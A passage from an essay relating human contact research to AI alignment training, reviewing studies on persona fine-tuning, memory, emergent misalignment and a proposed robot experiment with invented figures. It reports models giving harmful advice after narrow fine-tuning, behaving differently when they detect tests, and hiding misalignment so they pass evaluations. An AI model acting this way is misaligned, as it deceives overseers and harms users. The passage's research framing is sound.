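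Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, got a similar effect from much less material. They fine-tuned copies of a small model that had been trained only to be helpful, using 1,000 examples for each copy. Half of the examples were ordinary helpful answers, and half were responses to requests involving one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had rewritten the responses to harmful requests to fit one of four ethical codes, including one that put human wellbeing and authority first.

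The fine-tuned models became safer across many other kinds of harm. Their answers also tended to reflect the ethical code they were trained on. For example, the answers of a model trained on consequentialist examples agreed more with judging acts by their results than with following duties regardless of results. A few hundred examples can apparently be enough to influence what sort of character a model plays.

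### What lasts after a conversation

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. A conversation normally doesn't change the weights and only adds to the text the model is currently processing. A voter may still be a little warmer toward immigrants months after a ten-minute conversation on a doorstep, but a chatbot without memory retains nothing from a conversation when it starts the next one.

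Some AI systems use memory to learn from conversations after training. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, describes systems that improve without retraining by storing users' corrections and looking them up later. Others store past conversations and adapt to a user's personality. The customer-service agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) have fixed weights but write lessons into a memory after each conversation. Before an important action, they must search this memory and either follow any verified rule they find or explain why it doesn't apply.

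In two other projects, AI systems learn from users more directly. *ThinkFlow* (2026) refines its memory by predicting what the user will say next and learning from its mistakes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training the model itself on its conversations, to improve it in general and to keep adapting it to individual users.

These are research systems designed to improve service, not to increase concern. Stored notes are also more like a file that a new employee reads before each shift than a changed attitude. A note that one customer is grieving may lead the agent to treat that customer more gently, but it does not affect how the agent treats the next customer. Changing a model's shared weights, however, can affect everyone who uses it.

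An instruction can still work as well as training while it is in place. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model averaged 0.455 on five health and mental health tests, compared with 0.395 for a model that had only the usual training. Telling the model with only the usual training to act as a careful medical adviser raised its score to 0.483. But telling it to act as a bad one cut its score to 0.144, while the model trained on the added conversations fell only to 0.336.

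In Tice and colleagues' experiment, instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless was no substitute for training it on good examples. After further training, the model that had learned from ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time when given this instruction, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from good examples. Training seems more likely to produce lasting change, if only because the next user can leave out or contradict an instruction.

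### How far narrow training spreads

Among people, goodwill usually weakens as it spreads from a teammate to the teammate's group, but narrow training of a language model sometimes changes its behavior much more broadly than anyone intended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then produced harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash and arguments for wiping out humanity.

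Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and not just because it has become less capable. Later teams produced it with bad advice, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even innocuous-looking material such as aesthetic preferences. To check whether the bad answers were responsible, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers. Those models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

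Why it spreads so far is still disputed. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned from its original training text. Other explanations involve the intentions that the examples imply, or the training process itself. The spread is uneven. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models after fine-tuning on 13 sets of material and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

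Good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared their specially trained model with the ordinary one on 53 tests that other teams or projects had built independently. The specially trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In a stricter experiment, the special training conversations were all about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

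The special training may also limit later damage. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell:

| Test | Fall without the special training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

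Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the specially trained model. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so any large amount of such training might have given the same protection. The good examples that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining gave no consistent protection.

Contact researchers study whether goodwill toward one person extends to other people, while these experiments mostly test whether behaviour learned on one topic extends to other topics. A model could be honest about medicine, law and engineering and still put its user's convenience ahead of a stranger's safety, so the experiments don't show that concern would spread more easily in a network than in a person.

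### From users to everyone else

Commercial AI systems spend much of their training learning to please the person giving instructions. If this training worked like intergroup contact, some of the kindness they learn toward users might extend to bystanders, competitors and others outside the conversation.

In one control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same special conversations but rewarded the model only for being helpful and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. Practice at serving users in difficult situations apparently wasn't enough to produce these gains. However, the model already had plenty of training in helpfulness, so a little more may have made no difference, and the tests weren't designed to measure concern for third parties.

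The traits that did help included a concern for human welfare that went beyond obeying the user. A developer who wants an AI to protect strangers should therefore probably reward it for doing so, instead of hoping that its kindness to users will extend to them.

### Hostile users, dark stories and trained detachment

Bad encounters are linked to more prejudice in people, so it is reasonable to ask whether abusive users could teach a model hostility. The answer depends largely on which text the model is trained to imitate. In the fine-tuning that Domingues and colleagues used, the model learns to reproduce only the assistant's replies, and the user's words serve as context. Under such training, an insult should affect what the model learns mainly through the reply that follows it.

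This suggests that conversations in which a user is cruel and the AI stays patient should do little harm and might even help, but even a few in which the AI retaliates could be dangerous. Dark stories may work similarly. Many of the good documents in Tice and colleagues' collection showed an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, and they still improved the model's choices. Other methods could be more exposed to hostile users. A system like *ThinkFlow*, which learns to predict a user's next message, might learn to predict abuse, though it wouldn't necessarily become abusive itself.

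McAuliffe and colleagues found that people feel less concern when they try to stay objective, which raises a different worry. Developers might have good reasons to train a chatbot to sound detached, such as stopping lonely users from becoming too attached to it, but that training could also reduce the weight the chatbot gives to people's interests.

The inference is shaky because participants who tried to stay objective were probably holding back a reaction they would otherwise have had, and a model may have no such reaction. A detached manner can also go with great care, as it does in some surgeons. But the effects of other narrow training have spread well beyond what was trained, so it would be unwise to assume that training in tone affects only tone. A fair test would compare a model trained to be warm, one trained to be detached and one trained for neither. Without the third, a harmful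 effect of detachment could be mistaken for a benefit of warmth.

### Behaving well for the tester

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Language models can also pick up signs of a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

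A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it hasn't detected one. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the internal difference they had measured could distinguish real users' prompts from test questions. In all six models, at the best layer, it ranked a random pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The measure has a flaw that matters for research on empathy gaps. The original prompts contrasted a human user with an AI evaluator, so it may partly register "human or AI" instead of "real or test".

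Models sometimes behave differently when they notice a test, but the evidence on how often is mixed. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, some try harder to pass, while others comply more readily with harmful requests because nobody seems likely to get hurt. So a poor result in an artificial emergency may be as misleading as a good one.

The best remedy is to use material from ordinary life. Sixteen of the 53 tests in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study drew on real use of OpenAI's products, and the special training improved results on 14 of them. The average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. Part of that difference could come from models recognising the more artificial tests, but ordinary conversations may also have left less room for improvement.

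### How good is the analogy?

The best argument for the analogy is that developers have far more control over a model's experience than any contact programme has over a person's. The median programme in Lowe's review offered one hour of contact. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of good examples to a model's training data, which would take a person around 30 years to read, day and night. They could also remove most material about AI from the training data and compare the result with a nearly identical model that had kept it, which is impossible with people. If exposure can change a mind at all, language models seem unusually well suited to testing it.

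One argument against the analogy is that human programmes mostly try to undo fear, resentment or avoidance, and it isn't clear that AI systems have a comparable hostility toward humans. If they don't, there may be nothing for contact to repair, and the task is more like raising a child than reconciling two communities.

AI systems also have no known stake in how a meeting goes. A model gives up nothing by writing kindly about refugees. Christian footballers in Iraq, by contrast, had lost homes and had reasons to fear their new teammates, so their choice to train with them was meaningful.

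The most serious objection is that a model may imitate concern without any motive to help. This might not matter to someone the AI protects as long as the imitation is reliable, but it matters when the model plays another role or meets a situation unlike the examples it learned from. Domingues and colleagues note that some treatments for emergent misalignment only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but returns to its old behaviour in particular contexts. People can also hide their prejudices, but few can switch character as completely as a model can.

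The analogy between people and AI seems useful for norms but weak for anxiety and friendship. AI researchers may learn more from the methods of human studies than from the treatments those studies tested. Researchers took decades to learn that testing a contact programme requires a fair comparison group, a measure of behaviour that involves some sacrifice, and a follow-up. AI researchers can apply those lessons without assuming that machines are like people.

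### A test of exposure

A team could test in simulation whether first-person accounts of people's lives would make a delivery robot more considerate. They could use an existing model to steer the robot.

They would fine-tune ten copies of the model on accounts by people in difficulty, each followed by an AI's decision to help and its reasons. Ten control copies would get the same accounts and the same amount of training, but the AI in their texts would respond with competent advice about completing its task. Any difference between the two groups should come from the responses, not from extra text about people. Using several copies also shows how much the results vary by chance between training runs. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set of material, and asking one copy thousands of questions doesn't show how much a second copy would differ.

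The test could follow the design suggested earlier for *HarvestBench*, with a person, another robot or a rock in the way. The robot earns points for fast deliveries and loses the same number whenever it stops. The people in the test should differ from those in the training accounts. If the accounts came from English-speaking adults who used the robot, the test could include children, people who speak another language and passers-by who can't give it orders or rate its work.

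Before training begins, the team would publish its main outcome, the gap between how often the robot stops for another robot and how often it stops for a person. A negative gap favours people. Here are some invented results:

| Version | Stops for robot | Stops for person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| Exposure, outcome A | 52% | 80% | −28 points |
| Exposure, outcome B | 32% | 60% | −28 points |

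Exposure moves the gap by 18 points in both outcomes, but only outcome A makes anyone safer. In outcome B, the robot only becomes less considerate to other robots, so the team should report both rates as well as the gap. The robot's response to the rock shows whether it has learned to stop for everything, and the number of completed deliveries shows whether it has become too cautious to be useful. Too much caution is a realistic concern because Jagadeesh and colleagues' special training raised refusals in everyday chat from 1.5% to 2.7%.

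If the gap typically varies by about 10 points between copies with the same training, the standard error of the comparison is

10 × √(2/10) = 4.5 points

With ten copies of each kind, the experiment would then have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 13 points. Detecting an effect as small as those in most contact experiments would take many more copies.

The team could make the test harder to recognise by hiding the emergencies among hundreds of ordinary deliveries based on real routes. They could also check whether the exposed copies register the scenes as tests more strongly than the control copies do.

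Finally, they would repeat everything after further training. Some copies would learn an unrelated skill, such as writing code. Others would earn rewards for faster deliveries, so stopping for people would lower their reward. A third set would train on bad medical advice to test whether emergent misalignment removes the effect. The team should also rerun the test with the robot under a new name and in a new role, because it might stop for strangers only while playing the character from its training accounts.
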